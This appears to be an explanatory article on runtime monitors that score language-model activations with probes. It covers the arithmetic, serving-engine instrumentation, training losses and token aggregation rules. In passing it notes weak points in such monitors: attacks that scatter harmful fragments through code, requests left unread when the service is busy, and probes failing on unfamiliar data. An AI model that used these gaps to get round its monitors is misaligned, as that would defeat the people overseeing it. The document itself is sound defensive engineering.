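# Monitoring neural networks at run time with probes on their internal state

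## What a probe is and what a runtime monitor does with it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. A runtime monitor is a system that checks a network while people are using it and can block an answer, send the case for a closer check, log it or raise an alarm. The monitor may use only the network's inputs and outputs, or it may also use the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. A common tool for using these numbers is a probe, a small function that takes some of them and returns a score.

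Developers want monitors because they cannot fix every problem before release. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey of monitors for networks that interpret camera and laser-scanner data, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) point out that testing never covers every case a network will meet and that retraining a deployed network for each new failure is impractical. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, developers often worry about malicious users. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of work at Google DeepMind, that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough to stop such users.

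Monitoring a network is also harder than monitoring a boiler. A boiler monitor measures the pressure and compares it with a limit. A monitor on a pedestrian detector can't simply measure whether a pedestrian is there, because that is what the detector is used to determine. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the true answer is missing at run time, so the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence. The network's intermediate numbers are one source of that evidence.

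### One input, layer by layer

The simplest kind of network, which Cheng and colleagues use for their definitions, does its arithmetic in layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

This example uses an invented network with two input numbers, a middle layer of two neurons and one output. The input is (3, 1). The first neuron has weights 1 and -1, so it computes 3 - 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second has weights -1 and 2, so it computes -3 + 2 = -1, which ReLU changes to 0. The middle layer therefore outputs (2, 0). The output neuron has weights 0.5 and 4, so it computes 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 1, which is the network's output.

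The pair (2, 0) is an activation, meaning a number or list of numbers that a network computes at an intermediate step for a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input and last only as long as the computation needs them. For a monitor to use them, they must be copied out while the network runs. The place in the software or chip where this happens is called a reading point. Even this toy network has more than one possible reading point, since the second neuron's value could be copied before ReLU (-1) or after it (0).

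### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model does the same sort of thing with text, on a far larger scale. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors. From the result, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. All modern large language models use this design, which is called the transformer.

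The residual stream carries a vector, or list of numbers, for each token from layer to layer, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each token's vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

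Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's list to another's. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sporting gear, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. So a reading at one token can reveal something about all the text before it. There is no reason to expect the 517th number in the list to mean anything alone, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream and the weights that interact with it would not change the model's behaviour. If anything carries meaning, it is a weighted combination of many numbers, which is what the simplest probe computes.

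### A linear probe worked by hand

Work on monitoring uses the word "probe" in two senses. To an engineer, a probe is a point or device for getting a signal out of a running system. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report on checking running systems, uses the verb in this sense when it describes probing hardware with physical wires. In machine learning, a probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. From here on, "probe" means only the classifier, and the engineer's probe is called a "reading point".

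A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus one extra number called the bias. Write the activation as x, the weights as w and the bias as b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first line gives a raw score z, which can be any number. The second, the sigmoid function, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reading point delivers the activation (0.8, 0.1, -0.5), and the probe has weights (2, 0, -1) and bias -1. Then

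z = 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 + (-1) × (-0.5) - 1 = 1.6 + 0 + 0.5 - 1 = 1.1

and the sigmoid turns 1.1 into 0.75. This probe ignores the second number altogether. A large first number raises its score, and so does a negative third one. With a real residual stream the sum has thousands of terms, and the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

To train the probe, someone collects texts labelled, say, "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the network, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as well as they can. The network itself does not change. A score of 0.75 means a 75 per cent chance of harm only to the extent that the cases in use resemble the training examples and the scores match the real frequencies there.

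Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, stresses that a probe's good score shows a correlation between the activations and the property, but leaves open whether the network uses that property. The score may even reflect the probe more than the network. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomly assigned labels that they could get right only by memorising. Linear probes mostly did much worse on these labels than on the real task, while more complex probes often did well on both, which suggests that some of their success on the real task was memorisation too. Not knowing whether the network uses the property is a serious problem for someone who wants to explain the network. It matters less for a monitor, because an alarm needs only a correlation that holds. The main concern for a monitor is whether the correlation still holds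 when the inputs change.

### Thresholds and errors

A score does nothing until someone decides how high is too high. The threshold is the score above which the monitor acts. Here are nine invented requests, with the hand-worked case in second place:

| Request | Truth | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 |
| B | harmful | 0.75 |
| C | harmless | 0.65 |
| D | harmful | 0.60 |
| E | harmless | 0.40 |
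| F | harmful | 0.30 |
| G | harmless | 0.20 |
| H | harmless | 0.10 |
| I | harmless | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags A, B, C and D. C is one of the five harmless requests, so the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, is 20 per cent. The monitor misses F, one of the four harmful requests, so the false negative rate, the share of harmful cases missed, is 25 per cent. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without changing the probe. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false positive but misses D as well as F, so the false negative rate rises to 50 per cent. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every harmful request but flags two of the five harmless ones.

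Researchers often compare probes by their AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table has four harmful and five harmless requests, which make 20 harmful-harmless pairs. A and B each score higher than all five harmless requests, D scores higher than four, and F scores higher than three. The harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.85.

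AUROC does not account for how rare harmful requests are, and in practice they may be very rare. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still be useless at any threshold that keeps the number of false alarms manageable. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones, and the rates at threshold 0.5 carry over. The monitor catches 75 harmful requests and raises 200,000 false alarms. Even a false positive rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms.

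### What a monitor can read

Schotschneider and colleagues sort monitors for perception networks by whether they read the network's inputs, internal values or outputs. Their survey does not cover a fourth kind, which reads signals from the hardware.

An input monitor checks incoming data for anything unusual or forbidden, and it can act before the network computes anything. It does not observe how the network processes the input. According to the survey, such monitors do well on obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions.

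An output monitor checks the result, which is often what matters most, and needs no access to the network's internals. For a language model, a separate model called a text monitor can judge both the input and the output, and it uses nothing else. In perception, an output monitor often has little information beyond the network's stated confidence, which can be badly misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave a digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

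A network's internal values lie between its input and its output. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that these values can't contain more information about the input than the input itself, because each layer can only keep or lose what it receives. But the layers can put that information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same photograph printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to run. A probe uses work the network has already done, so for a language model the only extra computation is the probe itself. Schotschneider and colleagues list heavy computation as a drawback of internal monitors in perception, where many methods do more than take one weighted sum. In principle, a probe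 could detect anything the network has worked out but not expressed in its output. Researchers disagree about how much this adds in practice to a good reading of the text.

Hardware signals include values copied from the chip and indirect traces of the computation: power use, electromagnetic emissions, and the performance counters in which a processor tallies events such as memory accesses. The indirect traces could show that a computation took place, roughly how large it was, and perhaps that it departed from its usual course, but they are only distantly related to the meaning of a sentence. In principle, hardware readings have the advantage that they need not rely on the monitored software to report on itself. Ahrendt and colleagues mention special hardware access ports that often cause no slowdown and that leave the system indistinguishable from a standard one at the software layer.

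In all four cases, a reading is useful only if it comes in time. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges monitors for ordinary software on a scale from fully synchronous, where the program and monitor move in step, to fully asynchronous, where the monitor follows at its own pace. A synchronous monitor can hold an answer back. An asynchronous one causes less delay, but it may detect the harm only after the answer has gone out or, in a car, after the car has travelled some metres further.

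### Origins

Runtime monitoring is older than probing. Engineers have long checked running programs against rules, though the field that calls itself runtime verification grew out of a workshop founded in 2001. Much of its work is instrumentation, such as extra logging code, intercepted library calls, wires and ports. Trained probes came from people who wanted to understand networks. Belinkov traces them to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and co-workers, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and other properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks in 2016 and called their linear classifiers "probes". They compared them to thermometers placed at many points, and drew them with the symbol for a diode, a one-way valve for current, to show that a probe reads the network and sends nothing back. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error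 rate fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers. Alain and Bengio also built an extremely deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, and only by using the probes could they see that the first half carried no useful signal. All these probes were used to diagnose networks, not to intervene in what they did.

Probes and runtime monitoring came together when researchers began to treat a neural network as another running system to monitor. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which instrumentation characterises the system's behaviour, a monitor compares that behaviour with an acceptable range, and the result can trigger a fallback or an alert. In language models, diagnostic probes were adapted for monitoring with very little change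 to the arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues credit two papers led by Cunningham, from 2025 and 2026, with evidence that probing is a promising way to detect misuse and needs little computation. Their own findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. Monitoring is a harder test than diagnosis, where the data mostly resembles the probe's training data, because a monitoring probe has to handle whatever users send. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe on a small model from Google's open Gemma family that scored 99.6 on data like its training data and 29.5 on an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests.

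## Where a probe reads a language model's software, and what the reading costs

In the earlier example worked by hand, the probe's activation was already given. In a running language model, software has to copy the activation for every token out of the layer that computes it, without delaying the answer. The probe does very little arithmetic compared with the model. Most of the overhead, and most of the ways to get a wrong reading, come from getting the activation to the probe.

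### From a layer to a score

Developers write most language models in PyTorch, a programming library that represents each part of a network as an object called a module. An attention block and a whole layer are both modules. A developer can attach a function called a forward hook to a module. Whenever the module finishes computing, PyTorch runs the hook and passes it the module's input and output.

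Suppose a developer wants to probe layer 20 of a model whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. Before the service starts, the developer loads the probe's 4,096 weights and its bias onto the chip that runs the model, and attaches a hook to layer 20. When a user sends a 300-token prompt, the model processes all of it in one pass, called prefill. After layer 20 finishes, the hook receives a table of 300 rows and 4,096 columns, copies it, multiplies each row by the weights and adds the bias, which gives 300 scores. The later layers run as usual and produce the first token of the answer. After that, the model generates one token per pass, so the hook receives one row and returns one score each time. The score computed during a pass is for the token before the one being generated, because the model computes a token's activations only when it processes that token to predict the next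 one.

Where the probe's multiplication happens affects how much data must move between processors. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that runs probes and similar tools inside the software that serves a model. The system leaves the activations on the GPU, the processor that runs the model, and computes the score there. It sends only the score to the computer's main processor (the CPU), in the short gap between passes when the two processors synchronise anyway. The score takes a few bytes, compared with 8,192 for the activation at two bytes per number.

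### What serving engines complicate

Companies with many users run their models in a serving engine, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. These engines are fast because of a few optimizations, nearly all of which make a hook harder to use.

Batching makes it harder to tell whose activations a probe is reading. On each pass, the engine combines tokens from many requests, some of them prompts and some half-finished answers, into one table with one row per token. The rows don't identify the users, so a monitor needs the engine's own records to match each row to a user. A monitor would flag the wrong person if it had a fault like one reported to SGLang. The user who reported it got the right activations with one request at a time, but in a batch the engine attached several requests' activations to one or a few of the outputs.

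Engines also avoid waiting for the CPU. They record the GPU's whole sequence of operations once, as a "CUDA graph", and replay it at each pass with the same table sizes and memory addresses. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so an engine that uses one has to give up the recording and launch every operation separately. MindStudio's *Precision Data Collection in SGLang*, a manual for a tool that collects internal values, therefore tells users to switch graph mode off. A better solution is to write the copying step as a GPU operation and record it with the rest, as OrigaMI and DMI-Lib do. DMI-Lib, which Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, copies each activation into a reserved stretch of GPU memory, and a background process moves it to the CPU while the model keeps running.

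Fused operations cause a subtler problem. To save memory traffic, engines merge several steps into one, so the values in between never reach the GPU's main memory. The best-known case is FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and discards the attention scores, the weights that set how much each token draws from each earlier one. A probe on the residual stream does not need these scores, but some jailbreak detectors do. Blum and co-authors modified FlashAttention to keep only the scores above a cut-off. Since a token's scores add up to one, at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the text is. In their test on long texts, this raised the average time between tokens by 4.9 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent for recomputing the scores.

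Even the residual stream may not be stored where a developer expects it. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, notes that vLLM keeps a layer's latest output and the running residual in separate tables, which must be added to get the full residual stream. A hook that copied only one would feed the probe a list of the right length but with the wrong numbers, without causing a crash. Copying can also slightly disturb the model. When a reading point falls in the middle of a fused step, the engine must write out a value it would otherwise have kept at higher precision, which changes the rounding. Yu and colleagues found that most of their reading points left the model's output identical to the last bit, but a few did not.

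Models too large for one GPU are harder to probe because their activations can be spread across several. DMI-Lib runs a separate copy of itself on each GPU, where it captures and labels the local part of the activation so that another program can join the parts later. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that also captures the outputs of attention blocks and whole layers during the ordinary multi-GPU pass. A linear probe is easier to run across GPUs because its weighted sum can be split. Each GPU multiplies its part of the activation by the corresponding probe weights and sums the results. The engine then adds up one partial sum per GPU instead of moving thousands of numbers.

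The last complication is the cache. To generate a token, attention needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, which the engine stores to avoid recomputing them at each pass. If a new request starts with text the engine has already processed, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, the engine can reuse the stored keys and values and skip those tokens. It then computes no residual stream for them, so the hook receives rows only for the new part of the prompt. A monitor that needs a score for every token would have to store the old scores too. OrigaMI can't yet run different tools on requests that share a cached beginning.

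### Support in current tools

PyTorch hooks work on any model, but they are slow and can read values only at the boundaries of modules. Research libraries such as nnsight and TransformerLens give access to many more values but are even slower. Yu and colleagues read seven points in every layer and copied all activations to CPU memory. They measured a slowdown of 34 to 60 per cent with PyTorch hooks, 54 to 71 per cent with nnsight and 0.4 to 6.8 per cent with DMI-Lib. Blum and colleagues tested steering, which writes a changed activation back into the model, at a single layer. Steering raised the average time between tokens by 154 per cent with nnsight, 443 per cent with TransformerLens and 1.2 per cent with OrigaMI. The exact ratios deserve some caution because both teams were comparing their own systems with tools that researchers built for convenience. But the gap is too wide for that to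 explain all of it. The slow tools also lose time because they go through the CPU at every step.

vLLM's support changed during 2026. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) still describes the engine as giving no access to important internal states, and offers a plug-in that can save or edit them. The plug-in makes the model wait for each copy. At one request per second, Yu and colleagues found that users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, where plain vLLM took 12 to 34.

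Since version 0.18, vLLM has had a built-in way to extract activations, which Schmitt-Ulms describes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. The engine could already send activations to a "draft model", a small model that guesses the next few tokens for the large one to check. The new feature replaces the draft model with a dummy that stores the activations in its own cache, and a connector writes them to a file. The first version saved activations for prompt tokens only, but vLLM's documentation page, *Hidden State Extraction*, now lists an option to save them for the answer's tokens as well. Schmitt-Ulms counts chunked prefill, in which the engine reads a long prompt over several passes, among the features that work with extraction, while the documentation says that users must turn it off. The documentation recommends the feature for training draft models and for offline analysis. Because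 it delivers the activations as a file, it is well suited to collecting a probe's training data but not to stopping an answer halfway.

SGLang's option to return activations along with the response is the one in the bug report above. *Model Hooks*, a documentation page submitted to the project, describes a second way to read activations. In the server's settings, an operator names the modules to read, and SGLang attaches PyTorch hooks to them. Those hooks run on every pass and would have the usual conflict with recorded graphs.

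### Which layer

Kramár and colleagues read Gemini at a single layer in the middle of the model, whereas Anthropic's probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) read every layer. For each token, the activations from all layers form one list, and the probe has a weight for each number in it.

The researchers also tested what the extra layers contribute. The probe watched Claude Sonnet 4, and the test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. The paper acknowledges that it may undercount successful attacks, because an attack counts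 as blocked if the probe raises a flag at any point in the answer, even after some harmful text has appeared. The same rule applies to every probe, so it casts more doubt on the 1.4 per cent figure than on the ranking, though the ranking comes from only one model and one family of harms.

### Residual stream, attention or MLP

Each layer has an attention block followed by a second block called the MLP, a small network like the one in the toy example, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the residual stream. Within a layer, a probe can read either the stream itself or the output of one of the blocks before it is added.

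*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on open models, using probes that read all layers and scoring them by log-space AUROC. Ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate. The log-space version stretches the left end of that curve, where false positives are rare enough for a large service. The table gives the gains over the residual stream, in percentage points.

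| Model | Biology: best choice | Gain | Chemistry: best choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | attention | 1.5 | MLP | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP | 3.6 | MLP | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | attention | 2.4 | MLP | 10.9 |

The gains over the residual stream are large on chemistry but small on biology, where the better kind of output depends on the model. He et al. write that attention and MLP outputs consistently beat the residual stream, but this is true only of the better of the two. For Llama on biology, MLP outputs scored 3.5 points below attention outputs, which puts them about 2 points below the residual stream. A developer therefore has to test both kinds of output on the model and the harm in question.

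It is a little odd that there is any gain at all. Write h for the residual stream after a layer, h′ for the stream before it, and a and m for the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks. In the standard design

h = h′ + a + m

A probe that reads the residual stream at every layer can compute w · (a + m) by putting equal and opposite weights on h and h′. It can therefore use the sum of the two outputs, but it can't give a and m different weights. The gain may come from the freedom to weight them separately. It may also come from easier training, since a probe that receives a or m directly doesn't have to find pairs of large, nearly cancelling weights. The published comparison does not separate the two explanations.

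### Which tokens

Reading only the last token of the prompt takes the least computation. That token's activation draws on the whole prompt, and the score is ready before the user sees any of the answer. But the score can't reflect what the answer says. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter fragments of a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to put them together. They found that such attacks often became detectable only after the model had begun to reply, so their probe scores every token as the model generates it. Kramár and colleagues study only prompts, but they too read every token, since the harmful part of a very long prompt may be a few lines in the middle. Reading every token produces thousands of scores per conversation, so a monitor needs a rule for combining them.

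### The arithmetic

A linear probe on L layers of width d has L × d weights. Each weight costs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. As an example, Cunningham and colleagues take Google's Gemma 3 27B to have 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

A language model needs about two operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A text monitor built on Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. A probe on a single layer of the same width would need only 8,192. If the layer count and width were both twice as large, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, and the text monitor would still need over 5,000 times as many.

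These figures exclude the overhead of moving data, which is often larger. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that reading an 8,000-token text at four layers of Qwen3-8B, a model of width 4,096, produces 268 megabytes of activations. Reading all 36 layers would produce about 2.4 gigabytes for a single conversation. When the model produces activations faster than the link between GPU and CPU can transfer them, they accumulate in GPU memory until the model has to wait. Yu and colleagues deliberately caused this backlog with 325 reading points and a workload consisting only of prompts, which produces activations fastest. The workload took roughly seven to eight times as long as it did without monitoring. With a small set of reading points, the overhead was 13 to 32 per cent.

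DMI-Lib can avoid the wait by dropping some requests from observation when the link is full, starting with the newest. This is fine for research, but in a safety monitor, requests would go unread when the service is busiest, and an attacker could time an attack for those periods. Computing the score on the GPU avoids this problem because it leaves almost no data to move. Blum and colleagues measured nine tools in OrigaMI. A probe on one layer was among those that reduced throughput least, and the average loss across all nine was 1.84 per cent. Running six tools together reduced throughput by 9.7 per cent.

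### Heavier readers

Some probes compute more than a single weighted sum. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that the individual entries will be easier to interpret. Blum and colleagues found that running one autoencoder on a single layer raised the time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 per cent, and running them on five layers raised it by 13.5 to 42.8 per cent. Memory was as much of a problem as arithmetic. On Llama 3.1 70B, the autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, which the engine would otherwise have used for cached keys and values. This reduced the number of requests the engine could handle at once from about 50 to about 35.

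A different kind of heavy reader uses the monitored model itself. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, attach their monitors through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does without altering the original ones. A layer of the model normally multiplies its input h by a fixed table of weights W. With the adapter it computes

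h′ = (W + s × (α/R) × B × A) h

A is a table that reduces the input to R numbers, B is a table that expands them again, and α sets the strength. Training adjusts only A, B and the vector for one new token, the switch. The factor s is 0 for tokens before the switch and 1 from the switch onwards.

The adapter stays off until the user and the model finish their exchange, so the monitor doesn't change the model's answer. The monitoring software then appends the switch token and a question about the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer would have changed without the user's hint. With the adapter now on, the model processes the question while attending to the keys and values still cached from the exchange, and answers yes or no. The score is the probability of "yes".

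With this reader, the developer does not have to choose a single layer or token, because attention can reach the whole conversation at every layer. To check that the reader picks up internal state, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it. The trained monitor could distinguish the two cases even though the text held no clue to the sign.

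The adapter takes more computation than a probe and less than a text monitor. For a 14-billion-parameter model, a 3,000-token conversation and a 20-token monitoring question, the question takes about 20 × 28 billion = 560 billion operations, leaving aside attention to the cache. A text monitor of the same size would need 84 trillion to read the conversation, and the all-layer linear probe in the earlier example about 1.1 billion. The adapter saves computation over the text monitor only if the original cache is still in memory. In their experiments, Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the cache by running the same tokens through the model again, which was simpler and gave nearly identical results, but a service that did so would process the whole conversation twice. The adapter also runs only after the exchange has ended, so a service can use it to hold back a finished answer. To stop an answer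 halfway, the service would have to ask the question repeatedly as the answer grew.

### Keeping activations for training

Training a probe takes many passes over the same labelled texts, and rerunning a large model for each pass is wasteful. For probes on one layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend computing the activations once and storing them on disk. They used Google's AI chips (TPUs) to compute the activations, and after that they no longer needed a machine large enough to hold Gemini. They could train the probes on a small TPU set-up and evaluate them on ordinary CPUs, which let them try new designs quickly.

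The advice on whether to store activations for training depends on how many layers the probe reads. For 100,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each and a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the activations from one layer take about 2.5 terabytes at two bytes per number, which fits on a few ordinary disks. All 32 layers take about 79 terabytes, which have to be loaded again on each pass of training. Kramár and colleagues give this as the likely reason why Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes read every layer, recommend running the model during training instead of storing its activations.

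Long texts are hard to handle even when a probe reads only a single layer. The Gemini team's long prompts produced more activations than the TPUs' memory could hold, so the team loaded them in portions, alternating between the long and short datasets to keep the mix steady. A purpose-built loading system increased the chips' utilization about fivefold. Even so, training on long prompts cost over ten times as much as training on short ones for similar results, so the team had a strong reason to look for probes that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

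The stored activations also have to match those the probe will read once deployed. Schmitt-Ulms warns that the same model gives slightly different activations in vLLM and in Transformers, the library many researchers use, and that these mismatches have caused bugs in training draft models. A probe trained on activations from one and deployed on the other could have the same problem, so it is safest to collect the training activations from the engine that will serve the model.

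## Training a probe and scoring a long stream of tokens

Once a developer has activations and a label for each text, training a probe is a small optimization problem. The harder part is matching labels to activations, because a label usually describes a whole conversation, while each activation belongs to a single token. The developer therefore needs a way to train on labels that are wrong for many tokens, and a rule for combining thousands of token scores into one score for the text. On very long texts, a probe can catch nearly every attack or almost none, depending on the rule.

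### One training step

Training usually tries to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a harmful text, y = 0 for a harmless one, and p for the probe's score after the sigmoid,

loss = -y × ln p - (1 - y) × ln(1 - p)

The probe in the earlier worked example gave a text p = 0.75. The loss is -ln 0.75 = 0.29 if that text is harmful and -ln 0.25 = 1.39 if it is harmless. A score of 0.99 on a harmless text would give a loss of -ln 0.01 = 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

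Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a linear probe, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score z is simply p - y, so the update is

new wᵢ = wᵢ - r × (p - y) × xᵢ

where r, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The example had the activation (0.8, 0.1, -0.5), weights (2, 0, -1) and bias -1. If the text is harmful and r is 1, the weights become (2.2, 0.025, -1.125) and the bias becomes -0.75. The probe's score for the same text then rises from 0.75 to 0.83. Real training takes much smaller steps and averages over many texts. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues took 1,000 steps, each computed over the whole training set of 3,175 prompts, and saw little or no sign that the probes were memorizing it.

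The loss of a purely linear probe has only one lowest point, so the starting weights should hardly matter. Many newer probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so their results depend on the random starting weights, which a number called the seed determines. Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on a validation set, a separate collection of prompts. On the final test, the chosen seed's error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median seed's, though the median improvement was only 0.3, and for one design the error was slightly higher. By comparison, replacing a plain linear probe with the best design lowered the error by almost 4 points. For every design, some other seed would have done better on the test than the chosen one, so the validation prompts were only a rough guide to the best seed.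 *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one of its probes with three seeds and averages their scores.

### One label, thousands of tokens

A conversation might open with 2,000 tokens of ordinary chemistry and end with 100 tokens of instructions for making a nerve agent. The whole conversation is labelled "harmful", but that label is wrong for the first 2,000 tokens. *Safe responses matter* (2026), a paper on monitoring models that handle both text and images, treats this as multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a bag of items and the labels of individual items are unknown.

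The simplest approach is to give every token the label of its conversation, but Cunningham and colleagues explain why this works badly for a monitor that scores an answer as the model writes it. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the activations in the two openings are identical, because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. When the probe gives a token in the opening a probability p of being harmful, the loss is -ln p in the harmful conversation and -ln(1 - p) in the other. The sum of the two is lowest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give the harmless opening even odds of being harmful.

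Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's system, deals with this through two changes to training. The first is to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This sliding-window mean keeps a single odd token from flagging a whole conversation. The second change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe's own score is there:

loss = Σₜ uₜ × CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

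uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss from before, σ is the sigmoid, and both sums run over every position with a full window behind it. The weights uₜ come from a softmax, which makes them add up to one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

In an invented conversation with three smoothed scores, -3, -3 and +2, the softmax gives the last position 98.7 per cent of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, a plain average of the losses would be 2.07, nearly all of it from the low early scores. The weighted loss is only 0.17, so training leaves the early scores mostly alone. If the conversation is harmless, the plain average is 0.74 and the weighted loss is 2.10, because almost all the weight falls on the one false alarm. This suits a monitor that can stop an answer midway, since one false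 alarm anywhere in the text is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

Cunningham and colleagues found that each change lowered the success rate of attacks and that the two together worked best. Performance peaked at a smoothing window of about 16 tokens and fell with much smaller or larger windows. They also tried using the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This matches how a streaming monitor works, but it can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Starting with ordinary token probabilities and gradually shifting to this running maximum also did worse than the weighted loss.

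In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average:

Eₜ = α × zₜ + (1 - α) × Eₜ₋₁

A sliding window has to store the last 16 scores for every conversation in progress, while the moving average needs only its own previous value. Cunningham and colleagues chose the moving average for this convenience but did not try training with it, so the smoothing in use differs slightly from the smoothing in training. The size of the difference depends on α. The scores in a 16-token window are 7.5 tokens old on average. In a moving average, their average age is (1 - α)/α, which is also 7.5 when α is about 0.12. When α is 0.5, the average age is one token, and the moving average smooths very little.

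### Rules for scoring a whole text

A monitor that checks a prompt before the model answers uses an aggregation rule to combine the token scores into one. In the table, zⱼ is a linear probe's score for token j, and n is the number of tokens. The attention and MultiMax rules use yⱼ, which is token j's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. They also use learned lists of numbers, grouped into h heads. Each head has two lists, q and v, in the attention rule, but only v in MultiMax.

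| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) × Σⱼ zⱼ |
| Exponential moving average | maxⱼ Eⱼ, with E₀ = 0 |
| Attention | Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) × (vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)] |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | maxₜ of the mean of zⱼ over the m tokens ending at t |

Taking the mean of the token scores gives every token equal weight. Because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, averaging the activations first and then scoring the result, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) does, gives the same number. An attention probe uses q to compute each token's weight in the average and v to compute its score, so a token can have a large weight without a high score. MultiMax replaces the average with the highest token score in each head.

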